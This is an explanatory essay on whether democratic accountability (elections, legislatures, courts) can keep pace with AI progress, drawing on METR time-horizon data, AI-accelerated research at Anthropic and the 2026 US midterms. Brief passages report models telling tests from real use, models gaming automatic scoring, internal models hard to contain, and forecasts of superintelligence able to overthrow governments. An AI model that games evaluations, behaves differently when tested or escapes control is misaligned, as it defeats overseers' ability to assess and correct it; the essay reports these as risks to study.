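# AI development speed and the timetable of democratic accountability

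## What does democratic accountability mean, and why does its timing matter for AI?

Democratic accountability is the duty of those who hold power to explain their decisions to the public or its representatives, who can judge them and impose consequences. Most of the institutions that enforce this duty act at intervals. Voters get an election every few years, legislatures meet in sessions, agencies take comments on draft rules before issuing final ones, and a court case can take years to reach its last appeal. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time, now change within months. A company or a government can therefore make and fully carry out a decision about AI before anyone with the power to object has a chance to do so.

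### Actor, forum and three stages

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. This definition is narrower than the everyday use of "accountable", which is often little more than a compliment, and an observer can check whether it is met. The actor, such as a minister or an agency, has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor or journalist, receives information, can question the actor, and can pass a judgement that may have consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose them, but they have to be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely sharing information.

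Publishing information is therefore not enough for accountability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated safety frameworks, documents that describe how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such efforts are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these practices into legal duties. Without a legal duty, a framework gives the public information, but no particular forum can summon the company to defend it.

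In a democracy, these relationships form a chain. Voters delegate power to representatives, who (in parliamentary systems) delegate much of it to ministers, who delegate to civil servants. Each answers to whoever delegated the power, and voters can vote representatives out. Private AI developers are outside this chain because voters delegated no power to them. They answer to courts and regulators as far as the law provides, and elected officials answer to voters for that law, which adds a link to the chain and takes more time.

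Bovens also separates accountability, which comes after the fact, from control, which includes everything that steers conduct in advance, such as orders, budgets, laws and regulations. If a government required a licence before a company could release a model, that would be control, while a parliamentary inquiry into a release that went badly would be accountability. Expecting to be held accountable can also influence conduct, because a minister who expects a hostile hearing may change the policy beforehand. Some parliaments build on this by making ministers explain their position before negotiating in Brussels, and Bovens singles out the Danish parliament's European affairs committee as a very active example.

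Delay also makes officials less likely to act in anticipation of being judged, and this harm is easy to miss. A judgement due in four years has little influence on an official who expects to leave in two. Bovens describes how people join a committee, contribute rules of their own, and move on before the rules take effect or before anyone can see that the rules have failed. The organisation's conduct becomes a mixture of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", and the forum struggles to find anyone to question.

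A hypothetical case shows how each stage of accountability can come too late. In January a benefits agency starts using an AI system to screen disability claims. The annual report required by law reaches parliament in March of the following year. By then the supplier has replaced the underlying model twice, so the report's error rates describe a system no longer in use. When a committee questions the head of the agency in June, the official who approved the purchase has left, and no one can rerun the rejected claims to find out what went wrong because the supplier did not keep the old model. In the autumn parliament votes to end the contract, then learns that the agency dismissed its human assessors a year ago and cannot process claims without the software. The election comes two years later, when voters can no longer remove the responsible minister because he or she has retired.

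Everyone in this story followed the required procedure. The same timetable would have worked reasonably well with paper forms and permanent staff, because the March report would still have described the system in use.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) brings together work on the problem by lawyers, ethicists and engineers. In his chapter, Marchant divides the problem in two: legislators write laws as if the world won't change, and legal institutions are getting slower.

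The chapter's example of the first failing is the US Clean Air Act. In 1990 Congress imposed a scale of increasingly strict requirements on states with too much ozone in their air, and tied the scale to the limit then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years, so Congress could have foreseen a change. When the agency changed both the level and the way of measuring it in 1997, the scale stopped making sense, and extensive litigation followed.

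Marchant argues that institutions are slowing down, and that legislatures take up only a small share of the issues before them, often after a disaster, and may not return to a subject for decades. Agencies must complete a growing amount of analysis. Courts follow precedent, and a case can take years to reach its final appeal. In the antitrust case against Microsoft, the appeals court complained in 2001 that it was judging conduct from six years before, and that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

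Marchant calls the examples anecdotal and concedes that scholars dispute how far rulemaking has slowed, and why. Rates of technological change also vary. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every year or two for decades, which is too fast for almost any legislature to keep up with. But the chapter also cites growth of 4.7% a year in patent applications worldwide, which means the number doubles in about fifteen years, slowly enough for legislatures to keep up. The pacing problem is therefore better treated as a claim to check for each technology than as a general law. For AI, the case for it rests on measured progress over months.

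Where the problem is real, governments have two bad options. They can respond faster and risk ill-considered action, or keep their old pace and matter less, according to a 2003 RAND Corporation analysis that Marchant quotes.

David Collingridge described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, changing it is cheap, but nobody can predict its effects until it is well developed and widely used. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. The benefits agency is at this later stage because it has no assessors left.

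The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem call for different remedies, though they are easy to confuse. A parliament that could pass a well-drafted law in an afternoon would have no pacing problem, but it would still face the Collingridge dilemma because its members would not yet know what to prohibit.

Rapid AI development worsens both sides of the dilemma. Bengio and colleagues report that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, so dependence develops sooner. Knowledge about AI has not kept pace. Reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. The same report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may lock in ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

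That adds to Collingridge's version, since a bad rule can become as hard to remove as a bad technology. Marchant's chapter gives the example of the Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958 to ban any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists then thought carcinogens were rare, but evidence soon suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause some form of cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts repeatedly refused to let them, and Congress did not update the statute until 1996.

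Collingridge advised keeping mistakes easy to correct by leaving decisions decentralised, preferring flexible designs, and moving in steps small enough for people to learn from each one. This advice assumes that somebody can set the size of the steps.

### Why democratic procedure takes time

Some of the delay is waste, such as gridlock over a statute that everyone agrees is out of date, but much of it is intentional. Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy* goes further, arguing that democracy by nature slows decisions down to make room for public deliberation, citizen participation, parliamentary oversight and control by the courts.

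Deliberation has the oldest defence, which is that a legislature deserves its special standing because representatives with different opinions argue matters through at length. William Scheuerman's *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002) traces this view to Montesquieu. Alexander Hamilton made the same point in *Federalist 70*, one of the essays written to defend the draft US Constitution, writing that in a legislature "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit". On this view, a legislature that hurries gives up the deliberation that entitles it to decide.

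Hearing the people affected shows them respect and helps establish the facts. In an introduction to the volume by Marchant and colleagues, Andrew Askland argues that lawmakers cannot apply a principle well if they misunderstand the relevant facts. Disabled claimants, for example, would probably have known long before the annual report came out that the screening software was failing. Checks between branches also take time, because one body cannot review another's work until there is some to review.

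Stable rules are also valuable. People can plan around a rule, and officials can be bound by it, only if it lasts and they can tell what it means. Scheuerman calls these qualities constancy and clarity. Courts follow precedent for much the same reason.

The political scientist Juan Linz described democracy as government *pro tempore*, or for a limited time. The limit forces those in office to face voters' judgement, and it gives the losers a reason to accept defeat, since they will have another chance. But a term also has to be long enough for a government to do something voters can assess, so holding elections every six months to keep pace with AI releases would give voters almost nothing to judge.

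Executives can act faster than legislatures. Hamilton wanted a single president because one person could act with "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch". Scheuerman argues that this difference in speed matters more as economic and social change accelerates, because whoever can act quickly gains at the expense of those who have to deliberate. In an emergency, the executive can present deliberation as a luxury. The essay *Globalization and Exceptional Powers* describes the result across the richer democracies in the twentieth century, when legislatures declined and executives and administrators gained large, poorly defined powers to make law.

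The decline of legislatures relative to executives is easier to accept than the claim that social acceleration caused it. Wars and the growth of the welfare state also enlarged executives, and faster communication can help a legislature deliberate as well as rush it. In the *SLOMODEMO* research proposal, Kees van Kersbergen notes that the theory of social acceleration lacks causal and empirical precision. Even without the theory, a single executive can decide faster than several hundred legislators, which is an advantage when a problem is urgent.

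Legislatures that make law faster may end up with more obsolete law. Scheuerman gives the example of the US states, whose constitutions are easy to amend. In the nineteenth century, the states filled them with detailed provisions on railroads and commerce, many of which were soon out of date. An AI statute that names this year's techniques could also become outdated quickly, and any argument over whether to speed up government or slow down AI should consider that risk.

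### Three kinds of lag

"The law is too slow" can refer to three delays. Economists have long divided the delay in fiscal and monetary policy in a similar way.

*Recognition lag* is the time between a change in the world and when people in an institution with power to act learn of it. For AI, this includes the time needed to discover what a model can do, which may extend well past its release. *Decision lag* is the time from learning of the change to making a binding decision, such as a statute, final rule, judgment or vote. *Effect lag* is the time from that decision until conduct changes. Transition periods, appeals and hiring inspectors all lengthen it.

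The Delaney Clause was mostly a case of decision lag, because regulators saw the problem early but Congress took decades to act. In the hypothetical benefits case, parliament first faced a recognition lag, because the annual report was its only source of information. It then faced a possibly permanent effect lag, because its vote could not bring the assessors back.

The delays add up. Suppose regulators need six months to notice a new capability, a year to write a rule, and another six months before companies must comply. The rule then takes effect two years after the capability appeared. If developers replace their leading models every six months, the rule first applies to the fourth successor of the model that prompted it. It may still be a good rule if regulators aimed it at something all five models share.

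Shortening each lag has different drawbacks. Deliberation, hearings and checks between branches fall mostly within decision lag, so cutting it sharply means giving some of them up. Effect lag gives people fair warning and time to comply. Shortening recognition lag sacrifices very little. Governments could do it by requiring developers to report serious incidents within days, or by keeping a permanent staff of testers. These measures would cost money and raise some questions about confidentiality, but they would not reduce the time legislatures have for debate.

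## How fast is AI advancing, measured against a political calendar?

Judging whether an institution is too slow for AI requires comparing its timetable with a rate of AI progress. The best-known rate comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. METR tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

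In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour, and METR estimated that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins by timing people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. Where METR has no reliable times, it falls back on estimates. It then gives a model the same tasks, with tools, six times each, and looks for runs in which the model satisfied the automatic scoring without really doing the work. The last step, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, is to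 fit a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human working time, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half whatever the value of β.

The same curve gives horizons at stricter levels of reliability. If β is set to 1 for easy arithmetic, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about seven hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, but an agency that decides disability claims would care far more about the 99% horizon than the 27-hour one.

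The hours in a 27-hour horizon measure how hard a task is for a person, not how long a model works alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. A model's odds of success also vary among tasks of the same length. METR put the horizon of GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, at about two and a quarter hours. On tasks near that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

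### From a doubling time to a term of office

If the horizon doubles every d months, then over an interval of T months it grows by a factor of

2^(T/d)

because T/d is the number of doublings that fit into the interval. A two-year term holds about 6.7 doublings at 3.6 months each, which makes growth of about 100-fold. At seven months each it holds about 3.4 doublings, or 11-fold growth.

| Interval | Growth if d is 3.6 months | Growth if d is 7 months |
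|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1 year | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 2 years | 100-fold | 11-fold |
| 4 years | 10,000-fold | 120-fold |

A task length of 27 hours grows to well over a year of full-time work for one person if it increases 100-fold, and to about seven weeks if it increases 11-fold.

These figures are extrapolations of a trend, not forecasts, and extrapolations can miss widely. Starting from the one-hour horizon of March 2025, a seven-month doubling time would have given about seven hours by November 2026, and a 3.6-month doubling time about 47 hours. METR reported 27 hours, on a different set of tasks. Those two endpoints alone imply a doubling time of about 4.2 months.

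Small errors in d also have large effects over a long interval. If the true figure is 10% above or below 3.6 months, two-year growth could be anywhere from about 67-fold to 170-fold. The four-year row is little more than a calculation, because it would extend the horizon to more than a century of one person's work, and nobody has a test for tasks that long.

### What the trend leaves out

Unlike most office work, METR's tasks are mostly about software, are self-contained, and can be scored by a computer. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

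The speed-up may also be narrower than it appears. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress accelerated on three of four measures of capability in 2024, at about the time developers released reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Those three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can train models more easily because they can check answers automatically. The fourth, a test that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

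Models do worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. METR rates newer models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Epoch AI tried six models, including the top two on its own capability index, on real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

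The strongest challenge to the trend uses AI developers' own data. OpenAI and Google have published figures on the tasks their employees give to AI, and Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these with horizons extrapolated from METR's data. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. A weakness of this comparison is that the longer horizons are estimates derived from Epoch AI's index, not METR measurements.

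If Naam is right that the gap is a factor of 33, or about five doublings, then real work improving at METR's rate would trail the benchmark by about 18 months. An institution could use that delay, though it isn't long. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If so, the delay is getting longer, and the 100-fold figure for a two-year term is much too high for everyday work.

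The most capable models have become harder to measure. By May 2026 METR was warning that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Adding long tasks requires a lot of human work. Two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take specialists 3,200 hours. With few long tasks, choices in the analysis affect the estimates more. When METR fixed one statistical mistake in March, its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20% (METR 2026).

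METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the calculation to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. If METR overstates every horizon by the same factor, that factor cancels when one divides a later horizon by an earlier one. The error would not cancel if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for that.

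A doubling of the horizon also represents more progress at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Beyond half an hour, the relation between human time and difficulty for AI is steadier, which supports applying the formula to current models.

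### AI that speeds up AI research

The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but AI itself may be shortening it. Anthropic, which develops Claude, estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate. In an October securities filing, Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

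Neither share measures speed. If coding takes 40% of a researcher's week and AI cuts that time to zero, the research goes about 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60% takes as long as before.

A small team from METR tried to measure the speed directly by examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees over 11 weeks. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 times the earlier pace, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed. It falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

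A small experiment is broadly consistent with the central estimate. METR randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older model achieved in eight. The experiment was a pilot with a single task whose result was easy to check.

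Anthropic's formal threshold for such acceleration is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as the plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. If the acceleration continues, d will keep shrinking, and a growth figure calculated at the start of a legislative term will be too low by the end of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent continued acceleration.

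### Forecasts that disagree

Forecasts made in November 2026 differ by a decade or more. Earlier that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, was most of a decade away. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) gives an estimate of 2030 at the latest and plausibly 2027. Patel reasons that AI has advanced so quickly in fields with checkable answers that it will soon match the best human AI researchers, and that automated research will then compress a great deal of progress into a single year.

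The researcher Ege Erdil is more doubtful, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In a debate summarised in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, on the other side of the debate, put the chance above 50%.

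Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, expects the danger sooner. According to Dwarkesh Patel's paraphrase, he sees a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI's success in checkable work carries over to the rest of research, such as choosing what to study. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) concedes to the sceptics that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. The evidence from METR's judgement tasks supports the sceptics for now.

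None of these dates is firm enough to write into a statute, and Patel's moved by years within three months. New data can also mislead. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess was that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the January forecast much too conservative, while noting that the 95% confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours on its newer tasks, close to the January guess.

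Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress through 2030 will slow, continue or accelerate dramatically. Officials do not have to decide which forecaster is right, because even Erdil, the most cautious, sees a one-in-five chance of an upheaval before 2029, almost exactly when the current US presidential term ends.

### The adoption objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that capability is the wrong measure of AI's speed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Most economic and social effects come with adoption. Factories, for instance, gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned the buildings and the work to suit them, which took decades. If AI follows this pattern, legislatures have much more time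 than METR's chart suggests.

Current figures give the objection some support, even though AI has spread very quickly. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, compared with just over 800 million for ChatGPT in October 2025. At that rate the number of users doubles in about 20 months, more than five times the horizon's doubling time. Use is also uneven. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported adoption above 50% in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

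A count of weekly users includes people who ask for a single recipe, so it is a poor measure of how far organisations have changed. Such change is especially demanding in government. Drawing on research into digital government, Xavier (2026) argues in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that agencies benefit from AI only if they also change their routines, structures and culture. Where AI's effects depend on organisational change, as in public services and most jobs, a law that takes two years may still be in time.

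But some harms need very few users, so they don't depend on how many offices have reorganised around AI. A single group can carry out a cyberattack, and Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses in which AI companies found state-associated groups using AI tools in their operations. Several companies also added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

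Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society should put its main defences against misuse outside the model, for example in email filters and better-secured software. That is sensible, but hospitals and water companies have to adopt those defences too, and the slow adoption that delays AI's benefits also delays the defences. Attackers can move faster because they don't have to go through procurement.

AI research is another exception. A developer can use its own model to build the next one as soon as the model works, without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. Slow adoption therefore gives institutions more time to deal with some problems but hardly any for others.

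### Models the public has not seen

METR's 27-hour figure describes public models. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies have far more powerful models than those they sell, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believe their company can safely release its strongest models. Withholding such a model keeps it from criminals, but also from most outside researchers, and the company can still use it for research.

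For the public, the recognition lag begins while a model is still inside the company. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run its time-horizon tests, and publication can come much later. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, and they became public on 9 November, 47 days later. A more important assessment took longer. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came 113 days after 15 July, slightly more than one doubling time.

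Companies may also tell the public less than they tell an evaluator. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a fair reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a regulator or a legislative committee that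 can keep it secret.

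## Can elections hold anyone to account for AI in time?

Elections let the public itself act as the forum that holds officials to account, but they are years apart. Members of the US House of Representatives are elected for two years, the president for four, and senators for six, with about a third of the Senate up for election every two years. The European Parliament sits for five years and the UK Parliament for up to five.

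At METR's latest doubling time, the time horizon would grow about 100-fold during a House term. During a European Parliament term, it would double about 16.7 times at that pace. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would double 8.6 times, which is still 380-fold growth. The last European election was in June 2024, when the horizon was about 25 minutes, estimated by counting back from one hour in March 2025 at seven months per doubling. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, and the next European election is in 2029.

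### Removing a government early

Parliamentary systems can move faster because a government stays in office only while it keeps the confidence of parliament. In the UK, Rishi Sunak called an election on 22 May 2024 and lost it 43 days later. A governing party can change its leader even faster. Liz Truss announced her resignation as prime minister on 20 October 2022, and Sunak replaced her five days later. Germany took six months to change its chancellor after its coalition collapsed on 6 November 2024. It held an election in February, and the new chancellor took office on 6 May 2025.

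Voters have little control over this. A British prime minister chooses when to call a snap election, and the majority that could bring down a government usually supports it. Confidence votes are most useful when an ally defects. In November 2020, the Danish government ordered farmers to kill all their mink, without legal authority. In June 2022, a commission of inquiry reported on who was responsible. A party that had kept the government in power then threatened a vote of no confidence unless the prime minister called an election, and Danes voted on 1 November. The election came four months after the report, but establishing the facts had taken more than a year and a half. The prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, stayed in office after the election.

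The United States has no equivalent. However badly a president or Congress handles AI, the date of the next election stays the same.

### From a vote to a binding decision

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Some voters had effectively made their choice much earlier, because the party primary decides who wins a safe district. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. The winner could not take office for another six months.

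The old Congress keeps its powers until 3 January 2027, when the new members' terms begin and every unfinished bill lapses. The parties then assign members to committees, sponsors reintroduce their bills, and both chambers must pass the same text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicts that a strong bill on frontier models will pass in the first few months of 2027. If the president signed it in early May, it would become law six months after the midterm elections. If he vetoed it and Congress could not override him, supporters might have to wait for his successor.

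| Step | Months after the vote | Growth in horizon if d is 3.6 months | Growth if d is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Congress meets, January 2027 | 2 | 1.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| President signs a bill, May 2027 | 6 | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Next president takes office, January 2029 | 26.5 | 160-fold | 14-fold |

President Donald Trump's decision to sign or veto a bill therefore matters more to the timetable than any other step. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Trump has opposed slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the veto to restrict Congress to light regulation, an outcome he favours. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.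 On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might reach 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, a delaying tactic in the Senate. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

The Constitution also bars Trump, who holds the veto, from winning another term, so he won't face voters again. Voters can punish his party in 2028, but that is a weaker threat. Hashim still thinks Trump might sign a bill, because he hates losing and may blame the advisers who steered him towards the industry, and because AI companies are softening their opposition.

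A new majority may also fail to agree on anything. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises a warning from the journalist Casey Newton, who recalls that public anger at social media after the 2016 election never led Congress to pass meaningful regulation, and judges and juries ended up doing most of the regulating.

An election can change behaviour before it changes the law. Democrats will be able to block nominees, and Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, also lists investigations and spending negotiations among their new powers. Investors reacted before the new Congress was due to sit in January, and technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned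 expansion in US data centre capacity. If companies build less or test more because they expect a hostile Congress, voters will have influenced them well before any bill passes. But this influence depends on companies still believing that Congress will act, and a successful veto would weaken that belief.

### What voters reward

Retrospective voting means judging officeholders by what happened during their term. It works tolerably well for a recession, which voters can feel, but voters find it harder to reward officeholders for preventing a disaster.

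Healy and Malhotra tested this with natural disasters in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They combined data on election returns, federal spending and disaster damage in US counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They asked whether the president's party did better in a county when the government had spent more there over the previous three years on disaster relief, such as payments for lost crops, or on preparedness, such as flood defences. They controlled for damage, the party's previous vote share, lasting differences between counties and national conditions in each election year.

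Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes. The estimate was slightly negative, and the top of its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, is less than a sixth of the estimate for relief. Yet Healy and Malhotra found that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 in total. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

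Voters seem to have rewarded money they personally received. Only direct payments to individuals won votes, while relief that benefited a whole community, such as clearing debris, did not. Impatience, the obvious explanation, fits the data poorly, because voters did not reward even preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. They did not reward especially large preparedness projects either.

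The study covers federal spending on familiar disasters. Preparedness spending, excluding firefighting grants, never exceeded $1.59 per person in the three years before an election, so many voters may not have known about it. Even so, the study is a bad sign for preventing AI harms that have not happened yet. If an official makes a company delay a model that would have helped someone attack a water system, nobody receives a payment or sees the attack that did not happen, but the company and its customers will notice the delay. An official who thinks only about re-election would do better to wait for the attack and then compensate the victims.

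Better information might help. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes research that found people oppose preparedness spending because they lack information about its advantages over relief, not because they lack experience with disasters. If the same is true of AI, publishing credible test results would do more for accountability than waiting for voters to suffer harm themselves.

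### Public opinion and the 2026 vote

Americans were worried about AI's speed before the election. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with an overall margin of error of 2.9 points. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults told the same pollsters that keeping AI under human control should be an important priority for the government. The prospect of facing these voters within weeks did not move Congress. On 28 September, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) forecast at most a weak measure on electricity costs before the election.

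One reason is that neither party stood to gain much. In the September poll, 23% of respondents trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% said neither would do a good job. Voters in the last group have no obvious way to express a view on AI by choosing between a Democrat and a Republican.

Voters also had to weigh AI against the other issues on the ballot. Mills reports, in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026), that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. But when Buchanan's firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. By contrast, Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that a majority of voters told exit pollsters data centres were a top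 issue for them.

Both findings can be true. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and three in ten named the state of democracy. When people can choose only one issue, even voters who care a great deal about data centres may choose one of those two. Data centres also raise electricity bills, so some of the people angry about them were probably voting on the cost of living.

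PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took hard lines on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. In Ohio's Senate race, people who opposed data centres in their community voted for the Democratic winner, Sherrod Brown, according to exit polls from CBS News (2026). Many of these voters may have been Democrats anyway, so the polls do not prove that the issue won Brown any votes.

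These results don't show in any detail what voters want done about frontier models. Voters reacted to buildings they could see and bills they had to pay, much as Healy and Malhotra's research would predict. A member of Congress could honestly conclude from the same election that voters want mandatory testing of AI models, or that they want cheaper electricity.

### The industry's campaign money

The industry could also influence the election through super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. Crypto and AI groups together spent $250 million. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of this to crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI.

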